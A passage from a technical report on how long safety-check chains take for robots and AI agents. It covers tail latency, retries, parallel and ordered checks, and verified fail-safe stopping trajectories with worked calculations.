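The 95th percentile falls in the second row, so the chain's p95 is 1,200 ms, four times the sum of the individual p95s. Each check is slow too rarely to affect its own p95, but at least one of the three is slow often enough to raise the chain's p95.

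Adding up the p95s of the individual checks can also overestimate the p95 of the whole chain. If four independent checks each average 100 ms and vary in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 ms, each has a p95 of 133 ms. These add up to 532 ms, but the chain's p95 is only 466 ms because the four checks are rarely all slow at once. The sum is exact if the checks always slow down together, as they might on one overloaded processor.

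A designer can limit the share of slow approvals without knowing how the check times vary together. At most 5 per cent of actions exceed the p95 of any one check, so at most 20 per cent can exceed the sum of four p95 values. The share of CT-SAFR approvals that take longer than 462 ms could therefore be anywhere from close to zero to 20 per cent, not necessarily 5 per cent. It could be higher still if the 12 ms for the structural layer is too low, which is possible because Temel labels it a p95 in the table and a median in the text.

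The best remedy is to record the total time for each action and take the percentile of those totals. If a supplier provides only separate figures, the designer can ask for the 98.75th percentile of each of the four checks. At most 5 per cent of actions can take longer than the sum of those four figures, so the sum is a safe estimate, though often too high.

Even when the p95 is measured correctly, many checks will exceed it. A robot that requests an approval every ten seconds makes 2,880 requests in an eight-hour shift, and 144 of them fall in the slowest 5 per cent.

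### Worst-case execution time

A percentile describes measured runs, while the worst-case execution time is an upper bound on how long a program can take on given hardware, including in runs nobody has measured. Engineers can calculate this bound by finding the longest path through the code and modelling how the processor executes it. This works for a short program whose loops have fixed limits, such as a check that values fall within a range. It is harder on modern processors, where programs can slow each other by competing for memory.

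A common shortcut is to take the longest measured time, often with a margin added. Prahlad and colleagues did this, without a margin, for language models that coach a simulated driver. They ran each of three models 300 times and set its deadline to its slowest time, which was 186, 250 or 613 ms depending on the model's size. The models still missed some deadlines in use. The rest of the program competed for the computer, the coach called the model every 100 ms, and the model took longer when the car's speed changed rapidly.

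Some misses were likely even without these differences. If conditions stay the same, the chance that the next run is slower than all 300 earlier ones is 1 in 301. At ten calls a second, that is about one miss every 30 s. Pilz recommends using the highest of ten measurements as a machine's stopping time, and by the same reasoning, one stop in eleven would be slower than that. This does little harm with a mechanical brake whose times differ by a few milliseconds, but a language model's times can differ by a factor of ten.

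A language model stops only when it produces an end marker. *Adaptively Robust LLM Inference Optimization under Prediction Uncertainty* (2025) points out that the length of an answer largely determines how long it takes to generate, and that nobody knows the length until the model has finished. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) analysed real requests and found that answer lengths have a heavy tail, which means very long answers are rare but not rare enough to ignore.

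A cap on the number of tokens limits how long a model can spend writing its answer. Temel's model can write up to 2,048 tokens, which would take about 17 s at the speed of the driving coach's mid-sized model and more than two and a half minutes at the slower speed that Xu, Fan and colleagues measured on a desktop computer. Both times are too long for a chain that has to finish in half a second. A lower cap reduces the maximum time but may cut off the answer before the verdict. Prahlad and colleagues allow 30 tokens and instruct the model to put a one-word signal first, so a cut-off answer would normally lose only part of its explanation.

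If several robots share a server, even a cap does not limit the wait. *Flow-Controlled Scheduling for LLM Inference with Provable Stability Guarantees* (2026) proves that the server can't keep up when

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[lo + \tfrac{1}{2}(o + o^2)\right] > M$$

where $\lambda$ is the number of requests arriving per generation step, $l$ and $o$ are the lengths of the input and the answer in tokens, and $M$ is the number of tokens that fit in memory. Each request occupies memory for its input and for everything the model has written so far, so doubling the length of the answers more than doubles the load. Above the limit, the queue grows for as long as requests keep arriving at that rate.

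The time an open-ended search takes is just as hard to bound. Xu, Fan and colleagues gave two conventional planning programs 41 block-stacking problems with 10 to 50 blocks each. The programs reached the 300 s time limit on many of the larger problems but solved some large problems faster than smaller ones. A designer therefore can't predict the time from problem size alone.

The time needed to verify a supplied argument is much more predictable than the time needed to search for one. *Provenance-Isolated Epistemic Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a method for repairing failing computer systems that relies on this difference. Language models diagnose the fault and submit a step-by-step argument for a repair, and a small conventional program approves it only if enough independent sources of evidence support it. In a test with another program in place of the language models, verifying an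 argument took 0.07 to 0.28 ms. When the verifier had to find the argument itself among 80 or more irrelevant rules, it reached its step limit and refused the repair. The limit keeps the time short, but it also makes the verifier reject safe repairs.

### False rejections and retries

A chain rejects a safe action if any one of its checks does. If the checks make their mistakes independently, the chain's false-rejection rate is

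$$F = 1 - (1-f_1)(1-f_2)\cdots(1-f_n)$$

where $f_1$ to $f_n$ are the rates of the individual checks. CT-SAFR's 1.2, 0.3 and 3.1 per cent combine to 4.6 per cent. Ten checks that each reject 3 per cent of safe actions would together reject 26 per cent.

Very strict checks can stop a system from doing anything useful. In an early trial by He and Yu, the verifier blocked every unsafe repair but also blocked all 19 justified ones. Of the 140 arguments it rejected, 95 were valid. The program had discarded them because the models that submitted them had voted to wait or to gather more evidence.

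Each rejection usually leads to another round of planning and checking. Temel's figures suggest that CT-SAFR would reject about 21 per cent of proposals, made up of most of the 18.3 per cent that are unsafe and a few of the safe ones. If every rejection led to a new round, each round took 462 ms, and each new proposal had the same chance of passing as the first, the average checking time would rise by about a quarter. The p95 would double to 924 ms, because about one action in five would need a second round.

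A planner that fails once is likely to fail again. Xu, Fan and colleagues let a verifier send rejected plans back to a language model, with at most three attempts in total. Of the three versions of the model they tested, the most fully trained got 74 per cent of plans right on the first attempt and 77.5 per cent after retries. If each attempt had independently had a 74 per cent chance of success, about 98 per cent of plans would have passed. Most of the rejected plans still failed after all three attempts.

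The budget has to cover the largest number of rounds the design permits. With three retries, the checks alone can take 4 × 462 ms, or 1.85 s, more than three times the example robot's 550 ms. Adding 100 ms of planning per round and 100 ms for sensing and actuation brings the total to 2.35 s. The robot would travel 4.7 m in that time, beyond its 3 m sensor range.

CT-SAFR avoids most of this by retrying only after minor structural faults, which the first layer finds in 12 ms. Three such faults followed by a successful round take 498 ms to check, plus the time to write three new proposals. A physical violation stops the robot immediately, and serious disagreement among the five samples sends the decision to a person.

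### Times by type of check

Checks against fixed rules take almost no time. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, measured how long a program takes to compare an action with 32 rules. This time excludes enforcing the decision on real networks and computers. Searching text for set patterns takes somewhat longer, as *Autonomous Topology Mutation* (2026) found with a check that looks for sensitive passages in a prompt.

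Language models are slower because they write out an assessment. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a model that judges each step of a software agent, using about 195 tokens per check. It averaged 4.22 checks per task, which took 2.5 s in total, or 7 per cent of the task's running time. For a robot, that percentage would matter less than whether each check, at about 600 ms, finishes before the next movement.

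| Type of check | Typical time | Slow cases | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule lookup | 5–15 µs | Under 20 µs (p99) | Tallam |
| Text-pattern search | 0.24 ms | 0.40 ms (p99) | *Autonomous Topology Mutation* |
| Verification of a supplied argument, including the database commit | 0.53 ms | 0.58 ms (p95) | He and Yu |
| Physical limits of a robot | 14 ms | – | Zhong and colleagues |
| Geometry and collisions | – | 45 ms (p95) | Temel |
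| Five short language-model samples | – | 380 ms (p95) | Temel |
| Predicted outcomes of 16 actions, on the robot | 590 ms | 870 ms (p99) | Zhong and colleagues |
| Language model trained as a guard | 600 ms | – | *StepGuard* |
| Operator's response | 4.7 s | – | Temel |
| Language-model diagnosis of a system fault | 15.7 s | 40.8 s (p95) | He and Yu |

The typical times mix averages and medians from different computers, so only the large differences are meaningful. The slowest check takes about a million times as long as the fastest. In a chain that contains a language model, making the rule checks faster would save almost no time.

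The last row also shows how tail latency grows when a system waits for several models, since one slow model delays the whole group. He and Yu had five models examine each fault at the same time. The median time until all five had answered was 24.3 s, and the p95 was 97.6 s, more than twice the p95 of a single call.

He and Yu also tested their system on a real database cluster by shutting down the main server, forcing a copy to take over. The cluster's own software completed the takeover in about 10 s. With that automatic response switched off and a language model supervising, the takeover took 57 to 67 s. He and Yu caution that the two figures reflect different policies, so they are not directly comparable. In the supervised trials, the system waited 35 s for the old server's lease, a time-limited claim to be the main server, to expire. The model's own work took 6 to 12 s.

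## Running checks in parallel and choosing their order

The example robot spends 462 ms on its four checks, and some of that time is unnecessary waiting. The check of physical limits doesn't use the results of the check on the planner's reasoning, so the two could run at the same time. The time saved this way depends on which checks need results from other checks.

### The longest path

The designer draws a dependency graph, with a box for each check and an arrow from each check to any other that needs its output. A check can start once every check with an arrow into it has finished. The length of a path through the graph is the total time of the checks along it. Running all the checks takes at least as long as the longest path, however many processors the designer adds.

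With too few processors, it takes longer. Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting the Uncertainty of the Longest Paths*, use an upper limit that engineers call Graham's bound:

$$R \le L + \frac{W - L}{m}$$

Here $R$ is the time to finish, $L$ is the length of the longest path, $W$ is the sum of all the times and $m$ is the number of identical processors. The bound holds if no processor sits idle while a check is ready to run. *Efficiently Scheduling Parallel DAG Tasks on Identical Multiprocessors* (2024) gives the example of a graph with 100 time units of work and a longest path of 50. Two processors finish it within 75 units, and adding more can't bring the time below 50.

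A simpler arrangement runs the checks in groups and starts each group when the previous one has finished. *Exploiting Dependency and Parallelism* (2026), which covers tasks on graphics processors, proves that the total can't exceed the sum of each group's slowest time. The example robot needs two groups because its first three checks can all start from the planner's proposal, while the fourth, which prepares the operator's display, needs the result of the language-model check. The first group takes 380 ms and the display adds 25 ms, so the total falls from 462 to 405 ms. Two processors are enough, because one can do the 12 ms and 45 ms checks while the other runs the language model.

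Saving 57 ms lets the robot start braking 11 cm sooner and raises its highest safe speed from 2.10 to 2.18 m/s. The saving is small because the language model takes 82 per cent of the original time. Halving the language model's time would save another 190 ms.

The display doesn't need to be on the longest path, because it can't reject an action and the robot doesn't normally wait for the operator's reply. When Temel removed the display layer, the share of unsafe outputs stayed at 2.4 per cent. If the robot releases the action first and prepares the display afterwards, the chain takes 380 ms. When the robot hands a decision to a person, it still needs the display first, but it then waits several seconds for the answer anyway.

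Some graphs change from one action to the next. CT-SAFR, for example, skips the language model for routine tasks, which would cut the parallel chain to 45 ms. Gao, Zhao and colleagues calculate how likely each finishing time is when some branches run only some of the time. Their results differ by an average of 1.04 per cent from those found by trying every combination, and take about a millionth of the computation. Such a distribution can be misleading for a delay budget. CT-SAFR runs all its checks on high-risk operations, so the long times fall on the actions where delay may matter most.

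### Checking the steps of a plan at the same time

Suppose a household robot plans to heat a pot in seven steps: find the microwave, pick up the pot, find the microwave again, open it, put the pot in, close the door and switch it on. Whether the last step is safe depends on the six before it, so it seems the checks must run in order.

Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic*. In their system, VIRF, a language model writes a complete plan and a conventional program verifies it before the robot moves. For each step, the program updates a copy of the robot's scene description to show what the step would do. A logic reasoner then applies 114 rules about kitchens and actions to check whether anything in the scene has become unsafe. The description doesn't list the pot as metal, so the reasoner infers this from a general rule about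 pots. At step seven, it finds metal in a running microwave and rejects the plan.

Verifying one step takes 1 to 2 s, and the reasoner accounts for about 99 per cent of that time. VIRF therefore simulates all the steps in sequence first, which is quick, and saves a copy of the scene after each one. Checking step seven requires the scene as it would be after that step, but not the results for steps one to six. Separate threads can therefore check all the steps at once, and the plan passes only if every step does.

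At 1.5 s a step, simulation takes about 0.015 s and reasoning takes 1.485 s:

| Arrangement | Calculation | Time for seven steps |
|---|---|---|
| One step after another | 7 × 1.5 s | 10.5 s |
| Four threads | 7 × 0.015 s + 2 × 1.485 s | 3.1 s |
| Seven threads | 7 × 0.015 s + 1.485 s | 1.6 s |

With four threads, the reasoning takes two rounds because three of the seven steps have to wait for a free thread. An eighth thread would make no difference. The calculation assumes that the threads don't slow each other down, which is optimistic, since Wu and colleagues report that running many copies of the reasoner at once puts a heavy load on the processor. It also assumes that the simulation can work out what each step does without the reasoner's conclusions about earlier steps.

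There is little published evidence for the speed-up. Wu and colleagues report a time of about 3 s for "4 candidates", measured to the first result, but they don't give the number of steps or threads. The match with 3.1 s may therefore be a coincidence. If each candidate was a single step, checking them on four free threads should have taken no more than about 2 s. The verification algorithm printed in the paper is also sequential. It runs the reasoner after each simulated step and stops at the first violation. A results table lists an average "verification latency" of 25.5 s, but the same column lists 10 to 17 s for methods with no verifier, so the figure must include other work. A designer who wants to use this method should time the parallel version directly.

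On 210 simulated kitchen tasks, VIRF's final plans contained no unsafe actions and achieved 77.3 per cent of the goals, but it also rejected 20.2 per cent of the safe tasks. A person had corrected each scene description before these tests. Producing a description automatically took 168 s on average, and this step is also on the longest path. Cutting the checks from 10.5 to 1.6 s would therefore shorten the combined time for description and checking by only about 5 per cent. Parallel checking would help more if the robot could keep its description up to date between plans.

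### What prevents checks from running in parallel

A check that changes the action can invalidate another check's earlier approval. In CT-SAFR, the physical check tests the action that the planner proposed, but the language-model check then takes a vote among five newly generated answers and releases the winner. If the winner differs from the proposal, the robot carries out an action that the physical check never tested. Running the checks in sequence doesn't help, because Temel's procedure puts the physical check first.

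Testing the winning action after the vote fixes this and takes another 45 ms. The robot can prepare the display at the same time, so the chain takes 425 ms. When the vote confirms the original proposal, the first physical check is still valid and the chain takes 405 ms. Any step that changes an action should come before the checks that approve it, or those checks have to run again.

Some checks have to wait for another check's output. In an automated driving example from *Harness as an Asset* (Zhang, 2026), one step calculates how far a car can see in the rain, and the next tests whether it can stop within that distance. In Zhang's system, a language model lists the dependencies and a conventional program uses them to put the steps in order. The sorting is reliable, but it can't correct for a dependency the model left out. Zhang tested the system on engineering specifications, not moving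 machines, and notes that running steps in sequence is a practical concern when time is short.

Checks that share a processor may gain little from running together. *Offload or Overload* (2026) ran a robot-control model, $\pi_{0.5}$, on the same data-centre graphics processor as VLMaps, which builds maps that a robot can search using words. The control model's response time rose by 75 per cent when the two took turns, by 230 per cent when both ran without limits, and by 3 per cent when VLMaps was restricted to a tenth of the processor's computing units.

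Suppose two language-model checks of 380 ms each slowed each other down by these amounts. They would take 760 ms in sequence, 665 ms if they took turns and 1,254 ms if they ran without limits. Restricting one of them wouldn't help, because the chain needs both answers. The slowdown can be worse on smaller processors. *Cloud Is Closer Than It Appears* (2026), a study of braking, found latency spikes of 100 to 150 ms on a vehicle's own graphics processor even under a low additional load. An extra delay that long could use up all 145 ms that the example robot's parallel chain has to spare.

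Even with separate processors, running checks in parallel helps slow cases less than typical ones, because the chain still takes as long as its slowest check. In the earlier example, three independent checks each need 100 ms in 96 per cent of cases and 1,000 ms otherwise. Running them in parallel cuts the typical time from 300 to 100 ms. The p95 falls only from 1,200 to 1,000 ms, because at least one check is slow in 11.5 per cent of cases.

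A vote can sometimes avoid this wait. CT-SAFR's algorithm accepts an action when four of its five answers agree, so the robot could act once four matching answers have arrived and cancel the fifth.

### Order and early exit

A designer who has to run checks in sequence, perhaps because the checks share a processor, can still choose their order. If the sequence stops at the first refusal, a good order reduces the average amount of work.

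Paranjape, Mandal and Sun (2026), in *Optimality of Sequential Filtering Under Independent Cost and Selectivity Models*, prove a simple rule for independent checks: divide the cost of each check by its probability of rejecting an action, and run the check with the smallest result first. Suppose check A takes 20 ms and rejects 1 per cent of actions, while check B takes 40 ms and rejects 30 per cent:

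| | A first | B first |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 20 + 0.99 × 40 | 40 + 0.70 × 20 |
| Average time | 59.6 ms | 54.0 ms |

The ratio of run time to rejection rate is 20/0.01 = 2,000 for A and 40/0.30 = 133 for B, so B should go first even though A is faster. If B took 800 ms, its ratio would be 2,667 and A should go first, even though B rejects far more. Neither running the fastest check first nor running the strictest check first is a safe rule.

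The proof compares two neighbouring checks. If $c$ is a check's cost and $p$ is its probability of passing an action, running A before B is at least as good when

$$c_A + p_A c_B \le c_B + p_B c_A \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \frac{c_A}{1-p_A} \le \frac{c_B}{1-p_B}$$

Swapping two neighbouring checks doesn't change the average time spent on the checks before or after them. Any order that breaks the rule therefore contains two neighbours that the designer can swap without raising the average total time, and repeating such swaps leads to the sorted order.

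Databases use an equivalent rule to decide which search condition to test first. *Ordering Selection Operators Using the Minmax Regret Rule* (2015) points out that the ordering problem is solved only if the running times and rejection rates are known exactly. The rule also fails if the checks overlap. When two checks both look for collisions, the second finds few that the first missed, so its rejection rate across all actions overstates its usefulness. The designer should measure each check on the actions that would reach it.

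Temel's figures imply that CT-SAFR's structural, physical and semantic layers reject about 4, 5 and 10 per cent of all proposals. Dividing each layer's checking time by the share it rejects gives roughly 300, 800 and 3,900 ms. The existing order runs the layers from the lowest ratio to the highest, which minimises the average checking time. Checking takes about 402 ms per proposal on average, including rejected proposals, and would take 431 ms in the reverse order.

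An approved action still takes 437 ms to pass these three layers in either order, so early exit doesn't help the chain fit within the delay budget. Early exit does speed up retries, which can start as soon as one check rejects the action.

Parallel checks can also stop early if the first refusal cancels the rest. The example robot would then receive a refusal after 12, 45 or 380 ms, instead of 12, 57 or 437 ms in sequence. But the language model would start work on the roughly 9 per cent of proposals that a faster check then rejects. This wastes at most 45 ms of computing each time, but Temel notes that the energy needed for five samples is already a concern on a battery-powered robot.

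### Starting a check before the robot needs it

A designer can also start work before a check finishes, knowing that the work may be wasted. In OpenAI's software kit for building agents, safety checks on a user's request run alongside the main model by default. This saves time, but by the time a check fails, the model may already have used a tool, such as a program that sends a message. OpenAI recommends running the checks first when starting the model early would be too costly or risky. In a robot, the checks can overlap with each other and with planning, but the motors can't start until the movement is approved, unless it is easy to reverse.

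*AOSpec* (2026) describes a system that guesses a software agent's next action before the model has chosen it. The system runs the guessed action in an isolated copy of the environment. It uses the result only if the model then chooses the same action and the original environment hasn't changed since the system copied it. The time saved is at most the head start or the duration of the action, whichever is shorter.

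A safety check could use the same method. If a robot guessed the planner's proposal 300 ms early and began checking it, a 380 ms check would have only 80 ms left to run when the real proposal arrived. A wrong guess would save no time, and it could delay the real check if the processor were still busy. AOSpec can detect changes in its environment by comparing version numbers, but a warehouse changes all the time, so a robot would need to test whether a change affects the action.

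Copying the environment for each guess need not take much computation. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) presents a checker called Sentinel, which stores only the changes a proposed action would make. It tests its rules against the original data plus those changes and discards the changes if a rule fails. The computation needed to make a copy and apply the action depends on the number of changes, not on the size of the environment. When information is missing, Sentinel can return "indeterminate" instead of approving or rejecting the action.

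### Checking many steps in one model pass

A robot whose model predicts several movements at once usually carries out a fixed number of them before taking a new image. In *Dynamic Execution Commitment of Vision-Language-Action Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead use a check to choose that number each time.

In one set-up, the model produces eight versions of the next ten movements, and a program selects the most representative version as a draft. The model then predicts each movement twice more, once with all the earlier movements in the draft held fixed and once with the movements on which the eight versions agreed more closely held fixed. A movement passes if both new predictions are close to the draft, and the robot carries out every movement before the first failure.

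Ten movements need twenty new predictions. None depends on another's result, because each takes its fixed movements from the draft, much as VIRF's reasoner works from saved scenes. The model can therefore process all twenty in one batch. On a data-centre graphics processor, with a compressed version of the part of the model that generates movements, the batch took 21.1 ms of a 289.5 ms call. Twenty separate passes could take up to 422 ms if each took as long as the batch.

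In tests with a real robot arm, the method succeeded in an average of 84.6 per cent of attempts across four tasks, compared with 79.2 per cent for the best fixed number of movements. The gain came entirely from one task, hanging up a mug, where 12 of 20 attempts succeeded instead of 7, so it may not carry over to other tasks.

The check tests only whether the model's predictions are consistent. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it can't detect a wrong movement that the model predicts confidently every time. A robot would still need independent checks for collisions and physical limits, and a designer might be able to batch those checks in the same way.

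### Pipelining

In a pipeline, each stage works on a different action at the same time. *LITHE* (2026) pipelines a robot's control loop. A simple loop reads the sensors, computes a command and sends it in turn, so the processor sits idle while data travel to and from the motors. LITHE moves the transfers to a separate processor core, which sends one command while the main core computes the next. This adds a fixed delay of one cycle.

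Pipelining safety checks raises throughput but doesn't reduce latency, and it can increase latency if all the stages advance together. If the example robot runs its four checks as separate stages with a 380 ms cycle, the fourth check starts after 1,140 ms and finishes after 1,165 ms, more than twice the 550 ms available. Combining the first three checks into one stage cuts the total to 405 ms.

A higher rate can still help a feedback loop, because the robot holds each command for less time. The loop with a crossover frequency of 1 rad/s and a delay margin of 785 ms shows the effect:

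| Arrangement | Observation to effect | Control period | Delay including half a period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks in sequence, no pipeline | 662 ms | 662 ms | 993 ms |
| First three checks in parallel, no pipeline | 605 ms | 605 ms | 908 ms |
| The same, with a pipeline | 605 ms | 380 ms | 795 ms |
| The same, with two copies of the language-model check | 605 ms | 190 ms | 700 ms |

Only the last arrangement stays within the margin, and it needs a second graphics processor. It would still leave the loop close to instability.

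## Checking the next stretch of motion while the last one runs

Even with its checks running in parallel, the example robot still needs about 0.6 s from observation to effect. If it stood still during each cycle, it would be idle for much of the day. Planners for fast-moving robots avoid this wait by approving motion in advance. The machine follows an approved stretch of motion that ends in a safe stop, while its computers plan and check the next stretch. If the next stretch passes in time, the machine switches to it before the stop begins. Otherwise, it makes the approved stop.

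One cycle looks like this for the example robot, driving at 2 m/s with its four checks in sequence:

1. At 0 s, the robot is following stretch A, which has already passed the checks. Under A, it drives until 0.66 s, then brakes and stands still at 1.66 s.
2. Also at 0 s, the sensors take a reading. The robot calculates where A will have taken it by 0.66 s, which is 1.32 m further on, and plans stretch B from that point.
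3. The checks then examine the whole of B, which consists of driving from 0.66 to 1.32 s and braking to a standstill at 2.32 s.
4. At 0.66 s, the robot switches to B if B has passed, and takes a new reading for stretch C. If the checks have rejected B or are still running, the robot carries out A's stop.

The command to brake doesn't have to wait for the chain, because the checks approved it as part of A. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) applies the method to driverless cars and justifies it by induction. The car starts in a safe state with a verified fail-safe trajectory, a path to another safe state. It accepts a new plan only if that plan also includes a verified fail-safe trajectory, so it always has one to fall back on.

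### How far ahead the checks must predict

The checks judge stretch B using the reading from 0 s, but the robot may still be moving under B just before 2.32 s. The checks therefore have to predict the surroundings for 2.32 s. In general, the prediction horizon is

$$H = L + h + T_{\text{stop}}$$

where $L$ is the delay from the observation to the start of the stretch, $h$ is the interval between new approved plans, and $T_{\text{stop}}$ is the time the machine takes to stop. The observation is already $L$ seconds old when the stretch starts. The machine then follows the stretch for $h$ seconds, and if no replacement has arrived by then, it needs another $T_{\text{stop}}$ to come to rest.

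If the robot starts each cycle only after finishing the last, $h$ equals $L$ and the horizon is $2L + T_{\text{stop}}$, so each extra second of checking lengthens the horizon by two seconds. A 3 s check would raise $L$ to 3.2 s and the horizon to 7.4 s. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers nearly 12 m in that time.

Overlapping the cycles, a form of pipelining, shortens the horizon. If the robot takes a reading and starts a new plan every 0.1 s, the horizon with a 3 s check falls to 3.2 + 0.1 + 1 = 4.3 s. But 30 checks then run at once, which takes a lot of computing power. Each plan also starts from the position where earlier plans, still being checked, would put the robot. If one plan fails its check, the robot must brake, and the plans queued behind it no longer start from the right place.

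| Time for checks | New plan every | Horizon at 2 m/s | Distance a person walks in that time | Highest speed with 3 m sensor range, stationary obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.46 s | 0.66 s | 2.3 s | 3.7 m | 1.5 m/s |
| 0.46 s | 0.1 s | 1.8 s | 2.8 m | 2.0 m/s |
| 3 s | 3.2 s | 7.4 s | 11.8 m | 0.38 m/s |
| 3 s | 0.1 s | 4.3 s | 6.9 m | 0.72 m/s |

The last column comes from the stopping-distance inequality, with $L + h$ as the total delay. At 2 m/s without overlapping, the robot would travel about 2.6 m before braking and another 1 m while braking, but it has only 2.5 m of free distance, so it has to slow to about 1.5 m/s. The earlier limit of 2.1 m/s for the same checks applies only if an obstacle comes into view just as the sensors take a reading. If it appears a moment later, the robot doesn't detect it until the next reading, up to $h$ seconds afterwards.

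The designer has to choose $L$ as a time limit, not an average. If 5 per cent of approvals took longer than the limit of 0.66 s, the robot would begin an unnecessary stop about every 13 s. A limit of 1 s would prevent many of these stops but lengthen the horizon to 3 s.

### Predicting the surroundings

A longer horizon gives more time for checking, but it is useful only as far ahead as the machine can predict its surroundings. If a check allows for a person walking in any direction, then at a horizon of 7.4 s it has to treat everywhere within 12 m of that person as possibly occupied, and few plans through a busy warehouse would pass. Assuming that people keep walking at the same speed and in the same direction would leave more room, but then a person who turns around could make an approved plan unsafe.

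Stationary obstacles are much easier to handle because only the places the robot passes through matter, not when it gets there. *Bridging the Gap Between Safety and Real-Time Performance in Receding-Horizon Trajectory Design* (2018) gives the example of a Segway, a two-wheeled robot, that drives at 1.25 m/s and has 0.5 s to plan. It takes about 1.5 s to stop but covers at most 0.625 m while doing so. Planning for the full 2 s at constant speed would reserve 2.5 m of clear space. If the obstacles don't move, a 1 s trajectory is enough, because it covers 1.25 m, which includes 0.5 s of driving and the stop.

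Moving surroundings are also predictable if one controller moves everything in them. Li, Zhang and Zardini (2026), in *Certificate-Driven Closed-Loop Multi-Agent Path Finding with Inheritable Factorization*, keep a conflict-free plan that takes every robot in a simulated warehouse fleet from its present position to its goal. At each step, the controller searches for a more efficient plan. If it doesn't find one within the time allowed, the robots take the next step of the existing plan. That plan covers the whole job, so a slow search can reduce efficiency but not safety. This relies on every robot carrying out its moves perfectly. A stalled robot or a person in the aisle would invalidate the plan.

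With independently moving obstacles, the designer has to use their highest possible speed. Vaskov, Kousik and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Provably Not-at-Fault Control of Autonomous Robots in Arbitrary Dynamic Environments*, prove how far a robot's sensors must then reach:

$$\delta_{\text{sense}} \ge (t_f + \tau_{\text{plan}})\,v_{\text{rel}} + 2\varepsilon$$

Here $\tau_{\text{plan}}$ is the time allowed for planning, $t_f$ is the length of each plan, $v_{\text{rel}}$ is the highest speed at which the robot and an obstacle can approach each other, and $\varepsilon$ is the error in the robot's estimated position. In each plan the robot moves for $\tau_{\text{plan}}$ and then brakes to a standstill, so the bracket contains two planning times plus the stopping time. This sum equals the horizon without overlapping cycles. The Segway had 0.5 s to plan and took 1 s to brake. In tests it drove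 at up to 1.5 m/s among obstacles moving at up to 1 m/s, with a position error of 0.1 m, so it needed a sensor range of at least 5.2 m.

The method, called reachability-based trajectory design, does most of its computing before the robot sets off. A program calculates the area the robot could sweep on each possible trajectory, allowing for braking and any errors in following the path. While driving, the robot only has to choose a trajectory whose area avoids the predicted obstacles.

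Vaskov and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations with the Segway, each with one to ten moving obstacles. Using their planner, the Segway reached its goal every time and never hit anything while moving. A comparison planner had collisions in 7.6 per cent of runs. With a small electric vehicle, the collision rates were 0 and 17.2 per cent. Their planner was slower, averaging 1.17 m/s with the Segway compared with 1.37 m/s, and the electric vehicle sometimes got trapped and failed to reach its goal.

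Both planners had 0.5 s to plan and included a braking manoeuvre in every plan, so these results don't measure the benefit of having a stop ready. They suggest that a stop isn't enough if the check ignores how far the robot may stray from its path. The guarantee allows someone to walk into a robot that has already stopped, and it depends on correct predictions of where obstacles could go. In the tests with physical robots, the moving obstacles were virtual.

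### When a longer horizon makes the check slower

A check often takes longer when it has to look further ahead. Vaskov and colleagues' program tests the obstacles' predicted positions at short intervals, and the number of intervals grows with both the horizon and the relative speed. Suppose a check needs $k$ seconds of computing for each second of predicted motion, and the rest of the delay is $L_0$. Without overlapping cycles, the horizon becomes

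$$H = 2(L_0 + kH) + T_{\text{stop}} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad H = \frac{2L_0 + T_{\text{stop}}}{1 - 2k}$$

At $k = 0.25$, the horizon is twice as long as if the extra computing took no time. At $k = 0.5$, no horizon is long enough, because each added second of prediction gives the check half a second more but also adds at least half a second of verification. Overlapping cycles raise the limit to $k = 1$, provided the robot has enough processors.

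Some rigorous proofs far exceed either limit. In *Fully-Automated Verification of Linear Systems Using Inner- and Outer-Approximations of Reachable Sets* (2022), a program proved that a car could follow a path safely among six other vehicles despite disturbances. The manoeuvre lasted about 3 s and the proof took 64 s, or roughly 20 s of computing per second of driving. That is quick for this kind of proof and could be useful for testing a design in advance, but a car couldn't finish the proof while driving the stretch it had already approved.

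### Choosing the stop

The horizon includes the stopping time, so a gentle stop leaves less time for checks. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range* points out that a car braking comfortably takes longer to reach a safe state, and that the longer prediction can make it drive too cautiously. Its tests use a deceleration of 4 m/s² as a compromise. At that rate, a car stops from 50 km/h in 3.5 s, compared with 6.9 s at 2 m/s² and 1.7 s at 8 m/s².

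These times are long compared with some horizons in use. *VisioPath* (2025) describes a driving planner that verifies each trajectory 3.0 s ahead, in steps of 0.1 s. That horizon is too short to cover a stop from 50 km/h at 4 m/s². Hard braking at 8 m/s² leaves about 1.26 s for $L + h$, or 0.63 s each if cycles don't overlap, so the example robot's 0.66 s would be slightly too long. Even a long enough horizon would not cover sudden braking by a vehicle ahead, because the planner assumes that other vehicles keep their present velocity.

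A designer can reserve the most cautious predictions for the fail-safe stop. In *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024), a program chooses among driving behaviours, each of which must supply a planned trajectory and a fail-safe trajectory. The planned trajectory must obey traffic rules and the car's physical limits. The fail-safe trajectory must also avoid every place that other road users could reach in the worst case. Requiring the whole planned trajectory to avoid those places could rule out ordinary driving, since another car could in theory swerve into almost any lane.

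The safe state depends on the machine. The drone in *Safe, Aggressive Quadrotor Flight via Reachability-based Trajectory Design* (2019) finishes its previous plan and hovers if it can't find a new one in time, because it can land vertically from a hover. Each plan for the robot arm in *Reachable Sets for Safe, Real-Time Manipulator Trajectory Design* (2020) includes enough time to stop from the arm's highest joint speeds. A car changing lanes may do better to return to its old lane. The survey *Safety of autonomous vehicles* (2023) describes a method by Pek and colleagues that uses safe distances to verify a lane change and lets the car recover if the change becomes unsafe partway through.

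Sometimes the safe action is to keep moving. Agrawal, Chen and Panagou (2022), in *gatekeeper*, use the example of a drone mapping the edge of a wildfire. Hovering would be dangerous because the fire spreads, so the drone's backup is to fly directly away, faster than the fire can advance. The gatekeeper program takes a path from any planner and simulates following it until some switching time, then flying the backup. It looks for the latest switching time that keeps the drone safe, and the drone commits to the resulting trajectory until a new one passes the check.

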